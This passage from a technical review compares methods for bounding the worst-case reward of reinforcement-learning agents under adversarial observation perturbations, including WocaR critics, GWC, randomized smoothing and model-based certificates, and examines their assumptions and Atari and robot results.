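WocaR-DQN still collects all this data by playing the game throughout training. Liang and colleagues trained it for 6 million frames, the same number as the ordinary DQN. The critic needs no additional interaction because it reuses the transitions collected to train the policy. The extra network adds little time. Training took about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN.

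For robots, Liang and colleagues build on PPO, which updates the policy from fresh experience and then collects more. The critic learns from the same runs, about 2,050 steps per round, rather than from a buffer of old experience. Calling the robot version offline would therefore be misleading, even though no attacker perturbs these runs.

Learning from a fixed dataset is harder. An evaluator who has only hospital records or factory logs can minimize the same loss but cannot collect missing transitions. Nakanishi and colleagues also learn worst-case values from a replay buffer, but they do not address fixed datasets because these raise separate problems, such as states and actions unlike those in the data.

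The critic's output also differs from the game score because it discounts later rewards, and because Liang and colleagues clip rewards in Atari training and normalize them for robots. To bound the score, an evaluator would have to train the critic on the original rewards and account for the discounting.

### Continuous actions

For a robot, Γ is a box with a range for each motor's torque. Liang and colleagues search this box for the lowest critic value with 50 steps of gradient descent. The search takes about 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 transitions and accounts for 18% of training time. They found that 50 steps were enough to converge to a good solution, and expect the search to be easy because the box is usually small.

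If the search stops at a local minimum, though, the target is too high, and the critic may no longer be a lower bound. The box can also make the target too low, because it can contain combinations of torques that no single perturbation produces.

Whether the minimum over the box is a guaranteed lower bound also depends on how Liang and colleagues computed the box, and they give two accounts in their appendices. In one, they combine IBP and linear bounds, which would give a box containing every action an attacker can cause. In the other, they bound the policy network with PGD, which searches for extreme outputs and can miss them. That box might leave out actions an attacker can cause, in which case even an exact minimum over it would not guarantee a lower bound.

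### Errors in the critic's values

The lower bound holds for the exact fixed point, and a trained critic only approximates it. Suppose one exact update would change the critic's value by at most δ at any state and action. The contraction inequality then limits the distance to the fixed point:

$$\|Q_\phi-\underline Q\|_\infty\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the critic could be wrong by up to 10. Subtracting 10 from its values would restore the lower bound, but only if δ holds everywhere. An evaluator can measure the error at stored transitions but not elsewhere.

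Suppose the data from the three-action game contain many records of A and B but none of C. Training never fits Q(s, C) to a target, so the critic's value for C depends only on how the network generalizes. If the network outputs 8 for C, the estimate for the starting state is 6, as high as GWC. If it outputs −50, the estimate is −50, even though the game has no negative rewards. The training loss can be zero in both cases.

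Underestimates spread more easily than overestimates. A single underestimated action in Γ sets the value of the state, and later updates pass that value back to earlier states. An overestimate has no effect unless it is for the action that is truly worst.

Recording C alone is not enough. If D always followed C, the critic has no data on E and must extrapolate one step later. The same problem arises in states that the policy reaches only after several forced actions.

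Continued interaction can correct these guesses. WocaR-DQN sometimes takes a random action during training, so it will eventually try C and record the outcome. With a fixed dataset, the guess remains because no new outcomes are recorded. An evaluator who knows that no reward is negative could give every unrecorded action a value of 0. This avoids optimistic guesses, but it would value the starting state at 0 even if C led to a safe 9 points.

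### A policy that keeps changing

Stored transitions stay valid when the policy changes, but the correct worst-attack values change with Γ. Suppose an update makes the policy more stable, so that Γ at the second state no longer contains E. The correct values are now 8 for C and 6 for the starting state, but the critic may still output 0 for both until training revisits the relevant transitions.

During WocaR-RL training, the radius ε also grows gradually towards its final value. For a given policy, a larger radius can only add actions to Γ, so the correct values fall. A critic that lags behind this change overestimates them, and its estimates may no longer be lower bounds. Training the policy to give similar outputs for similar observations has the opposite effect on the correct values, because it shrinks Γ.

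An evaluator can remove this problem for a finished policy by freezing the policy's weights and training the critic further on the stored data. But most of that data may still come from older policies that visited different states. Nakanishi and colleagues describe this mismatch as a remaining challenge for robust training from a replay buffer.

### False inclusions over a long episode

A small rate of false inclusions can make the lower bound useless over a long episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at each of 1,000 steps and no attacker can change any of its actions, so its true worst-case reward is 1,000. At each step, there is a 1% chance that loose bounds add an episode-ending action to Γ. The first such action appears after about 100 steps on average. Because the bound assumes the robot takes the worst action in Γ, it counts no reward after that point and comes to about 100 points.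 Halving the rate of false inclusions raises it only to about 200.

GWC would have the same problem, since an action that ends the episode has a very low nominal value. But GWC can miss a harmful combination of false inclusions if each one looks harmless by itself, while the Bellman update finds such combinations as reliably as it finds real attacks. Tighter network bounds therefore help more in this method than in GWC, where ruling out one action can lead the greedy run onto a worse path. Here, shrinking Γ never lowers the fixed point, which remains a lower bound as long as Γ still contains every forceable action.

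Nakanishi and colleagues added a worst-attack critic to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions that learns from a replay buffer. The combination worked on two simple pendulum tasks. On four simulated robots, it worked early in training, but its performance collapsed on all four as the attack radius grew, even with tighter bounds than IBP.

They suspect that the policy never learned to act well on perturbed observations, because its updates involved no attacker. The actions an attacker could induce at the next state would then get worse as the radius grew, and the critic's values would keep falling. One of their methods failed similarly on Ant when they removed the attacker from the policy updates. Loose bounds may also have contributed, since even tighter bounds can include actions that no allowed perturbation produces. The search for the worst action used only five gradient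 steps, but this doesn't explain the fall, because a poor search would make the values too high.

Despite the collapse, worst-attack critics can work with a replay buffer. WocaR-DQN uses one and trained successfully on Atari, where the actions are discrete. Nakanishi and colleagues conclude that the technique suits methods such as PPO, and that robust training from a buffer with continuous actions needs a different approach.

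### Later methods with worst-case values

Virtual Alternative Training (VALT) searches over perturbed observations instead of a set of actions. The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's, so the policy's Q-network also estimates how good each perturbation is for the attacker. VALT therefore doesn't train a separate value network for the attacker or use additional environment steps for it.

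One version, VALT-SOFT, replaces the strict minimum with a softer one. The attacker chooses observations at random, preferring those that lead to low values, and pays a penalty for departing from a uniform choice:

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\tilde s\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha\big)$$

Here p is the uniform distribution over the ball, V(s, s̃) is the policy's value in state s when its observation is s̃, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose only two observations are permitted, with values of 10 and 6, and α = 4. The attacker picks the worse one 73% of the time. Including the penalty, the state's value is about 7.5, between the worst case of 6 and the average of 8. A smaller α brings it closer to 6.

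Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this softer update is also a contraction. Without SAC's separate bonus for random actions, the update's fixed point is at or above the worst-attack value, so it is not a lower bound. The softer target is meant to make training more stable.

The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes the value at the worst observation it finds with the average value over random ones. The weight on the worst observation rises from 0 to 1 during training. At 1, the formula is again the strict minimum, but the search for the worst observation takes only two gradient steps and can miss a harmful perturbation. WocaR-RL with valid bounds can instead include a harmless one, so the two methods tend to err in opposite directions.

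VALT needs relatively few environment steps, from 0.5 million on Hopper to 3 million on Ant. For most tasks, Nakanishi and colleagues filled about half of its replay buffer with actions taken in response to perturbed observations. With VALT-SOFT on Ant, using only perturbed observations made training too pessimistic and spoiled the policy.

*TCRL* applies the same idea to safety costs, such as penalties for entering a hazardous area. The worst case is the highest cost, so its Bellman operator takes the maximum over forceable actions, and a larger action set gives an upper bound on cost. The method then trains the policy to keep this worst-case cost below a limit.

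The published training loss takes a minimum where the operator takes a maximum, which may be a misprint. If an attacker can choose between later costs of 0 and 5, the operator uses 5 and the published loss uses 0. A program that followed this loss would learn the lowest cost an attacker could cause, which is useless as a safety limit.

*TCRL* is also meant to handle attackers whose perturbation at each step depends on the previous one. Its operator does not include this dependence and allows every perturbation in the ball at every step. Because the dependence only restricts the attacker's choices, the resulting upper bound is still valid if all the attacker's perturbations stay inside the ball, but it may be loose.

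Andam and colleagues use worst-attack values to limit how the policy changes during training. Their method, RaC-Mono, is meant to ensure that no update lowers the policy's worst-case reward. It estimates an update's effect on that reward from the worst-case advantage, which is how much better an action is than the state's worst-attack value, using transitions that the current policy has just collected without attack. The method is based on a proved bound, but the program drops one of the bound's terms and replaces a maximum over all states and actions with the largest value in the collected data. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that an update can therefore lower the worst-case reward, and they derive a limit on the loss from dropping the term.

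## Other bounds that avoid new rollouts under attack

Besides the worst-attack critic, four other approaches avoid runs under attack. They need different inputs, and they don't all bound the same quantity.

| Approach | Inputs | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Drop bound | States from nominal play, the policy network, the largest possible reward | The gap between nominal and worst-case reward |
| Q-value bound | One observation, the Q-network | The nominal value of one action |
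| Randomized smoothing | Runs with random noise added to the observations | The reward of the noisy policy under attack |
| Model-based bound | A model of the environment, the policy network | The worst-case reward in that model |

### Bounds on the drop in reward

If an attacker can barely change how a policy acts, it should not be able to lower the reward by much. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2020. They measure a change in behaviour by the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. Let D(s) be the largest distance an attacker can cause at state s, and R_max the largest absolute reward. According to the theorem, an optimal attacker lowers the policy's value at any state by at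 most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,\max_s D(s)$$

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues pointed out that the constant is wrong, because the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. Their corrected bound is

$$J-J_{wc}\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb E_{s}\big[D(s)\big]$$

Here J is the policy's expected discounted reward without attack, and J_wc is its reward under the optimal attacker. The average is over the states the policy visits without attack, with a state at step t weighted in proportion to γ^t.

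With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. But the original bound can fail. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a policy earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2. At each step, an attacker can make it take a wrong action with probability 0.1. If it does, it earns −1 at that step and every later one, for a discounted total of −2. The value under attack satisfies V = 0.9(1 + 0.5V) + 0.1(−2), so V is about 1.27 and the drop is about 0.73. This exceeds the original bound of 0.6 but is within the corrected bound of 0.8.

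Andam and colleagues also replaced the maximum over states with an average, which matters more for a deterministic policy. For such a policy, D(s) is 1 if an attacker can change the action at s and 0 if it can't. The maximum is therefore 1 if any state is vulnerable, while the average is the share of vulnerable states in nominal play. This share is at most 1 minus the ACR, if the ACR uses the same weights. An evaluator can compute the bound from a log of nominal play, with no record of what happens after a forced action.

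The bound is rarely useful. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and an ACR of 99%, the average distance could be 0.01, so the bound allows a drop of 20,000 × 0.01 = 200. This is the whole range of possible discounted totals, from −100 to 100. At RADIAL-DQN's ACR of 99.4% on RoadRunner, the bound would still allow a drop of 120. To guarantee a drop of no more than 10, the evaluator would have to certify all but one in 2,000 decisions.

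For a deterministic policy, the same log gives a tighter bound. An attack changes nothing before the first uncertified decision. If that decision comes at step t, the attacker can lower the total by at most 200 × γ^t. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of being uncertified, this limit averages about 101. That is half of what the general formula gives, but still a very large drop for a policy with an ACR of 99%.

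### Using the cost of each action

These bounds assume that any changed action could be disastrous. Andam and colleagues derive another that takes account of how much forced actions cost. It uses the nominal advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s):

$$J-J_{wc}\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s,\,a\sim\text{attacked policy}}\big[A(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_s\big[D(s)\big]$$

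The first term sums the losses from single forced actions at the states visited in nominal play, and the second accounts for the other states that an attack leads to.

Suppose no advantage is larger than 0.1 in absolute value, the average distance is 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The first term is then at most 0.1 and the second is 19.8, far below 200. A simpler argument gives a still tighter bound. The total drop is exactly the sum of the discounted nominal losses along the attacked run, so if no action loses more than 0.1, the drop is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, even if the attacker changes every action. The published bound is tighter than this only when the average distance is below about 0.005. Both bounds also need the largest advantage over all states, which can't be obtained from a log of nominal play.

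A third bound from Andam and colleagues uses worst-attack values but adds nothing for an evaluator. Its first term equals minus the drop, and moving that term to the other side of the inequality gives the corrected bound above.

The formulas are more useful in training, where they give a reason to penalize the distance D(s). When Andam and colleagues added this penalty to WocaR-RL, the lowest score across three families of learned attack rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. They also trained agents with a limit on the drop in reward, set as a share of the nominal reward. On Hopper, an agent trained with a 20% limit earned 2,276 without attack and 1,074 under the strongest attack, a drop of 53%. The limit applies to discounted rewards during training, and the program estimates some terms and omits others, so a trained agent can exceed the limit.

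### Lower bounds on Q-values at one observation

An agent can also compute bounds while it is running. An attacker may have altered the agent's observation, but the true state lies within ε of it. CARRL, the method of Everett and colleagues, uses linear relaxation to find a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all states within ε of the observation. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound. This needs only the network, the observation and a radius, which can differ between sensors. GWC also uses bounds on Q-values, but it computes them around the true state to find out which actions an attacker could force.

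Suppose the Q-values of three actions lie in the intervals [2.0, 2.6], [1.7, 2.1] and [1.2, 1.8] over the candidate states. CARRL takes the first action. Everett and colleagues also certify how much worse this choice could be than the best action at the true state. They subtract the chosen action's lower bound from the highest upper bound, which gives 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6. The evaluator can tighten this bound to 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 by leaving out the chosen action's own upper bound, since an action can't be better than itself.

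Neither number bounds the reward of an episode under attack. Everett and colleagues train the Q-network on unperturbed states and assume that it has converged to the optimal Q-function. Its values therefore don't account for later attacks, and neither does GWC's ranking of actions. In the three-action game, even a perfect lower bound for C at the starting state would be 8, but an attacker who can force E next reduces the total reward to 0.

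Adding up the certificates would account for later attacks. If the Q-values are exact and the loss is at most c at every state the agent visits, its expected reward is at most c/(1 − γ) below the optimum. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 10 for a loss of 0.1 per step and 60 for a loss of 0.6. The certificates have to cover the states that the attacked run reaches. The agent can compute them during the run, but an evaluator can't get them from a log of nominal play.

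### Where worst-case action rules help

A rule for choosing actions can improve decisions without giving a useful bound on total reward. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, from November 2026, tests a rule similar to CARRL's. The agent tracks every state that could be the true one, given its observations and actions so far, and takes the action whose lowest Q-value over these states is highest. The experiments apply this rule and the ordinary rule to the same Q-function, which separates the effect of the rule from the effect of training.

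One test uses a 5-by-5 grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. The attacker may report a neighbouring cell. Each agent's result is its lowest score across 21 learned attackers and a run without attack. Over 500 trained agents, this result averaged −744 with the worst-case rule and −976 with the ordinary rule, and the worst-case rule did better for 448 of the agents.

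This protection lowered scores when there was no attack. The same Q-functions averaged −15 with the ordinary rule (median 7) and −687 with the worst-case rule. About 70% of unattacked episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps. The agent saw its true cell but couldn't know that, so it usually had to allow for three or four possible cells. When a bomb was next to one of them, the agent often avoided the moves that led to the gold. 268 agents scored lower without an attack than under any attack.

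The worst-case rule reduced reward without attack much less when perturbations were small compared with the map. In a continuous version of the grid, 5 units wide with a perturbation radius of 0.25, the worst-case agent averaged 3.7 without attack, against 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning. When an attacker searched for the most damaging of 32 perturbations at each step, the worst-case agent averaged 2.0 and ordinary Q-learning −20.8. Results were less clear on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. In five comparisons against attackers trained to tilt the pole, the worst-case agent won three, tied one and lost one. One of the wins is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker had never managed to end an episode in training.

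### Adding noise to the policy

Randomized smoothing bounds the total reward of a noisy version of the policy, not of the original. Wu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. For their whole-episode bounds, the evaluator runs this noisy policy many times without an attacker and records the total rewards. Unlike the tree search in the same paper, these bounds require no forced actions.

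The noise over an episode of H steps is one long list of random numbers. An attacker who can shift each observation by a Euclidean length of ε can shift the centre of this list by at most ε√H. If that shift is small compared with σ, the attacked and unattacked lists have similar distributions, so runs that were common without attack can't become very rare under it. This leads to a bound on percentiles. The p-th percentile of reward under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without attack, where

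$$p'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\Big)$$

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the noisy policy earns 100 points in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest. With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the shift is one standard deviation. For the median, p = 0.5 and p′ = 0.159. The 15.9th percentile of the unattacked rewards is 100, so the median under attack is also 100. The attacker therefore can't make the policy fail in more than half of its runs.

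Wu and colleagues also bound the average, by subtracting the largest change that the shift could cause:

$$\text{average under attack}\ \ge\ \text{average without attack}-\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min})$$

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible totals. In the example, the bound guarantees an average of only 10, down from 90. Wu and colleagues found this bound much looser than the percentile bound in their experiments too.

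*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces ReCePS, a method that gives a tighter bound on the average reward. It treats an attack as a change in how likely each run is and limits that change with a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The evaluator then solves a convex optimization problem to find the lowest average reward that any permitted change could produce. With total-variation distance as the divergence, a shift of one standard deviation can move at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or 38.3%, of the probability from one set of runs to another. In the worst case, all of it moves from runs that earn 100 to runs that earn 0, so the average falls from 90 to 51.7. A divergence that fits Gaussian noise more closely raises the bound to 61.

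*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends ReCePS to evaluators who care about more than the average. It replaces the expected total X with

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

which gives more weight to bad outcomes. If a policy earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average is 5, but with β = −0.6 this measure is about 1.15. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, policies trained with a risk-averse objective generally had higher certified bounds, even for the ordinary average. The bounds rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8, where the policies had become too cautious.

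A machine-repair problem in the same paper suggests why. Repairing a worn machine costs 2, and repairing a broken one costs 5. A risk-averse policy repairs earlier, so a small error in the reported wear is less likely to delay a repair until the machine breaks down. The lunar-lander results may also have a statistical explanation. With σ = 0.05 and a total shift of 0.2, the total-variation limit allows 95% of the probability to move, so the bound depends mostly on the worst rewards, which risk-averse training is designed to improve.

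The perturbation budget in this paper covers the whole episode, whereas GWC allows a perturbation of size ε at every step. The derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. The paper supports this assumption by citing a 2021 proof by Kumar, Levine and Feizi that an attacker who spreads its budget over an episode and reacts to what it sees can be reduced to one who uses it all at the start.

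### Limits of smoothing

All these guarantees hold at a chosen confidence level, because the evaluator has only a sample of runs. If totals range from 0 to 100, a standard correction for 1,000 runs at 99% confidence lowers an estimated average by about 5 points. Long episodes are a bigger problem for the percentile bound. If H rises from 100 to 1,000 in the example, p′ for the median falls to 0.0008, and the evaluator needs about 3,800 runs before even the lowest recorded reward is a valid bound at 95% confidence.

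The perturbations that GWC considers are far too large for these bounds. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 screen by 1/255 shifts the screen by a Euclidean distance of 0.33, which adds up to 14.7 in Euclidean distance over 2,000 decisions. Even if σ were 1, the full range from black to white, p′ for the median would be below 10⁻⁴⁸, and no feasible number of runs could estimate that percentile. Smoothing works better when the state is a few sensor readings, episodes are short and shifts are small.

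An evaluator who wants the guarantee also has to deploy the policy with noise and accept any loss of reward it causes. The method still requires runs in the environment, although noisy runs on a physical robot are probably much safer than greedy ones.

### Replacing the noisy runs with a dataset

Yao and Du (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove this last requirement. They use CoinDICE, which estimates a policy's average reward by weighting stored transitions and gives a confidence interval for the estimate. If the policy would take an action in a given state four times as often as the dataset shows, the reward recorded there counts four times. Because CoinDICE needs only stored transitions, Yao and Du can apply it to a noisy policy without new runs.

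Their experiments cover CartPole, HalfCheetah and a simulated reaching arm. They report that their confidence intervals were about as long as those from the method of Wu and colleagues, which uses live runs, and became shorter with more data. On CartPole, where the average reward per step was 1.0, the interval was 0.0648 long for a policy trained on ordinary data and 0.0161 long for one trained on data with some perturbed observations.

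A short interval doesn't show that a policy is robust, though, because the interval's length measures how precisely the method estimates the average reward. A policy that never gets any reward could have an interval of length zero. The CartPole policy with the shorter interval had a lower average reward. Reward per step is also a poor measure for CartPole. The standard task gives 1 point for every step until the pole falls, so a policy that fails early has the same average as one that never fails, unless the calculation counts the steps after a fall as zeros.

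More importantly, Yao and Du's theorem covers the noisy policy without an attacker, and the perturbation radius does not appear in it. In their lower bound on the average, ε stands for a probability of error.

The radius appears only in the percentile formula borrowed from Wu and colleagues. That formula requires the total rewards of individual noisy runs, but the offline algorithm produces one estimated average for each set of noise samples. Suppose the noise makes half of all runs earn 100 and the other half 0. The 15.9th percentile of the runs is 0, but every estimated average is close to 50. The 15.9th percentile of those averages is therefore also close to 50, and it would be wrong to use 50 as a bound on the median under attack.

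Their lower bound on the average could still support a valid offline bound if combined with the total-variation argument. If the data show that the noisy policy averages at least 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an attack can shift the noise by one standard deviation, the average under attack is at least 90 − 38.3 = 51.7. This needs no percentiles, but the dataset has to contain the actions the noisy policy takes.

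### Bounds through a model of the environment

An evaluator with an explicit model of the environment can calculate an attack's effects without carrying it out. If the model is exact and has few enough states, the evaluator can compute the worst-case value directly by solving the Bellman equation for the optimal attacker.

If the policy sees only part of the state and relies on memory, the only change to the calculation is that each entry in the table has to combine a true state with a memory state. A Pong policy, for example, may have to remember the last frame to know how fast the ball is moving, so its next action depends on its memory as well as on the current observation. With 1,000 true states and 50 memory states, the table has 50,000 entries. The resulting value assumes that the attacker knows both states, so it remains a valid lower bound against an attacker who knows less.

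Leaving a policy's memory out of what the attacker sees can make the policy look much safer than it is. The agents on the 5-by-5 grid remember which cells they could be in. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* reports that the worst-case agent scored an average of −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell, and −435 against attackers that could also see the agent's list of possible cells.

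A model can help the policy as well as the evaluator. On the continuous grid, one agent used the true rules of movement to exclude positions it could not have reached. Another considered every position within ε of its latest observation, as CARRL does. Under the search attack, the agent with the model averaged 2.0 and the other averaged −26.0. Without an attack, they averaged 3.7 and −0.6. This is not a direct test of CARRL, because both agents had also learned their Q-values with a worst-case rule.

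When the states are continuous, the evaluator can track a range of possible states instead of a table. At each step, it uses network bounds to compute a range of actions from the range of observations, then uses the model to compute a range of next states from the ranges of states and actions. The sum of the lowest possible rewards at each step is a lower bound on the total reward for the episode.

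The ranges can grow quickly. Suppose a robot's position is x, its policy moves it by −0.5 times the position it observes, and an attacker can change the observation by up to 0.1. If the robot starts at the centre, x = 0, it never gets further than 0.1 away, because each move halves its previous distance from the centre and adds at most 0.05. Simple interval arithmetic ignores the move's dependence on the position, so the radius r of the range becomes 1.5r + 0.05 at each step and reaches about 5.7 after ten steps. If the reward is minus the distance from the centre, the bound on the reward at the tenth step is about −5.7, while the true worst case is about −0.1.

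CAROL (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, 2023) follows this approach with a model learned from data. It also uses the computed bound as a training signal, which encourages policies whose ranges stay narrow. Because a learned model can be wrong, the evaluator has to widen the range at every step by the model's largest possible error. In the robot example, an error of up to 0.01 per step raises the true limit on the distance from 0.1 to 0.12. As with a simulator, the certificate holds for the real robot only if the model is equally accurate in the states an attack would lead to.

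## Greedy and offline estimates on the same policies

GWC and a worst-attack critic both start from the action sets Γ. Both could be computed for the same policy and compared with the reward under the strongest known attacks. However, GWC is a game score and a critic's output is usually a discounted value, so the two can't be compared directly.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both calculations need the same frozen policy weights, norm, radius and network bounds. If an evaluator used plain intervals for GWC and CROWN for the critic, the sets Γ would differ, and the effect of tighter bounds could be mistaken for an advantage of the critic. GWC covers a whole episode, while a critic gives a value for one state, so the evaluator should average the critic's values over the states where the greedy runs began.

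Two networks trained with the same method do not count as the same policy. Oikarinen and colleagues report an SA-DQN for Freeway with an ACR of 1.000 at ε = 1/255, so an attack within that radius should leave its ordinary games unchanged. The SA-DQN that Liang and colleagues tested on Freeway scored the same 30 points without attack, but PA-AD lowered its score to 20.1 at the same radius. Rounding the ACR could hide about one uncertified decision per game, but that is unlikely to explain a loss of ten crossings. The two groups probably tested different networks or used different set-ups, so a GWC from one paper and an attack result from the other may not describe the same agent.

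Discounting can hide most of the damage from an attack. Suppose an agent scores a point in Freeway at every 60th decision, for 33 points in a game. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total at the start is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{33}0.99^{60k}\approx 1.21$$

If an attack prevents every point after the fifth, the score falls 85%, from 33 to 5, but the discounted total falls only 5%, to 1.15.

Clipping also removes differences in size between large rewards, and rescaling can't restore them. Ten rewards of 100 and ten rewards of 1,000 both add up to 10 after clipping, although the game scores are 1,000 and 10,000.

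It is simplest to convert the greedy run to the critic's scale. The evaluator already has every reward from that run and can clip and discount them as in the critic's training. The converted total also tests the critic. In a deterministic environment, the critic's exact value at the start is the lowest discounted total over all action sequences drawn from Γ. The greedy run is one of those sequences, so its total cannot be lower. If the critic gives 7 and the greedy run gives 6, the critic is too high by at least 1. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the critic is accurate, because both estimates can overlook the same low-reward action sequence.

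The evaluator can also compare game scores by playing a second run that takes the action in Γ with the lowest critic value instead of the lowest nominal Q-value. With an exact critic, this run would go through C and E in the three-action game and score 0, while the ordinary greedy run scores 6. In a deterministic environment, neither run can score below AWC, so the lower score is the better estimate.

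### Critic values during training

Liang and colleagues compared their critic's estimates with rewards under attack on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Ant. They trained policies with ordinary PPO, SA-PPO (PPO with the penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020) and WocaR-PPO. Every 20 training rounds, they attacked the current policies and recorded the lowest reward. The critic's estimates followed the same trend as these rewards, and both rose for WocaR-PPO.

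This is encouraging but weak evidence that the critic measures robustness. A robot that learns to walk further will usually earn more with or without an attack, so an estimate of nominal value could show a similar trend. Comparing finished policies with similar nominal rewards would be a stricter test. WocaR-PPO also trains the policy to raise the critic's values, which could reward the policy for exploiting the critic's errors. The rise in actual reward under attack suggests that such exploitation was not the main effect.

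The plots can't show how far the critic is from the true worst case, because Liang and colleagues normalized the rewards used to train it. If the normalizing constant doubled during training, the critic's values would halve even if the worst-case reward stayed the same.

Oikarinen and colleagues report GWC only for Atari games, while Liang and colleagues plot critic values only for robots. Neither paper gives both estimates for the same policy, and neither do the papers by Wu and colleagues and by Andam and colleagues, so the results allow only indirect comparisons.

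### Atari agents under a learned attack

Liang and colleagues tested their own SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN agents on four Atari games. The table gives average scores without attack, under ten-step PGD and under the learned attacker PA-AD.

| Game | Agent | Nominal | PA-AD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
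| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 20.1 | 30.0 | 9.5 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 18.5 | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,054 | 1,176 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,035 | 1,176 | 508 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,096 | 1,214 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,638 | 38,432 | 20,678 | 5,516 |
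| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 36,310 | 38,576 | 1,290 |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 38,954 | 38,720 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN has the highest score under PA-AD in every game at both radii, but some of its leads are small. On RoadRunner at 1/255, it leads SA-DQN by 522 points, while the standard deviations are above 3,500. Its lead on BankHeist at 3/255 is much clearer.

GWC and PA-AD rank the other two agents, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN, differently. At radius 1/255, RADIAL-DQN scores higher than SA-DQN under GWC in three games and ties it on Pong. Under PA-AD at the same radius, SA-DQN scores slightly higher in all four. The gaps are small and the networks may differ, so the PA-AD results don't prove the GWC ranking wrong, but they don't support it either.

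The estimates disagree most on RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues found a GWC of 0 for SA-DQN, yet the SA-DQN that Liang and colleagues tested kept 86% of its nominal reward under PA-AD. This makes loose bounds a more likely explanation for the zero, because PA-AD, unlike PGD, accounts for how a perturbation affects later rewards.

But against standard DQNs, PGD did more damage than PA-AD in all four games at both radii. On RoadRunner at 1/255, for example, PGD lowered the score to 0, while PA-AD lowered it only to 842. The learned attackers were evidently not optimal in these cases, so SA-DQN's worst-case score could also be lower than its score under PA-AD.

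### Certified scores for the same training methods

Wu and colleagues applied their smoothing methods to nine training methods, six of them on Atari games. On Freeway, their tree search ranked RADIAL first, followed by SA-DQN trained with network bounds, SA-DQN trained with PGD, adversarial training and training with random noise. GWC also puts RADIAL-DQN ahead of SA-DQN on Freeway.

This agreement is weak evidence, because the GWC ranking on Freeway is the same as the ranking by nominal reward. The two papers may also have tested different RADIAL networks. Wu and colleagues took theirs from the project's first code repository, while the published GWC paper links to a second one. Wu and colleagues also describe their network's training as minimizing an upper bound on the perturbed loss, which matches the earlier version of RADIAL-DQN. If they tested that version, the two rankings disagree,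 because its GWC on Freeway is lower than SA-DQN's.

The smoothing noise level σ also affects the ranking. On Freeway, RADIAL's certified radius for single actions peaked at 1.6 when σ = 1. At σ = 4 it had fallen, while both versions of SA-DQN had radii above 2.

The certified scores can't be compared with GWC scores for three reasons:

- Wu and colleagues measure perturbations by their Euclidean (ℓ2) length. A Euclidean radius of 1.2 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, which the GWC tests at 1/255 do not allow.
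- Their scores belong to smoothed policies, not to the original networks.
- Their tree search covers only the first 200 steps, in which an unattacked Freeway agent scores about three points. With σ = 0.75 and a radius of 1.2, the search certified two points for RADIAL.

On Pong, the tree search ranked the SA-DQN trained with network bounds ahead of RADIAL. ACR gives the same order, but both agents have a GWC of 21. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong was small when the ball was flying away or had left the screen, and large when it was coming towards the agent's paddle. The actions that an attacker could change most easily were therefore the least important ones, which may explain the tie.

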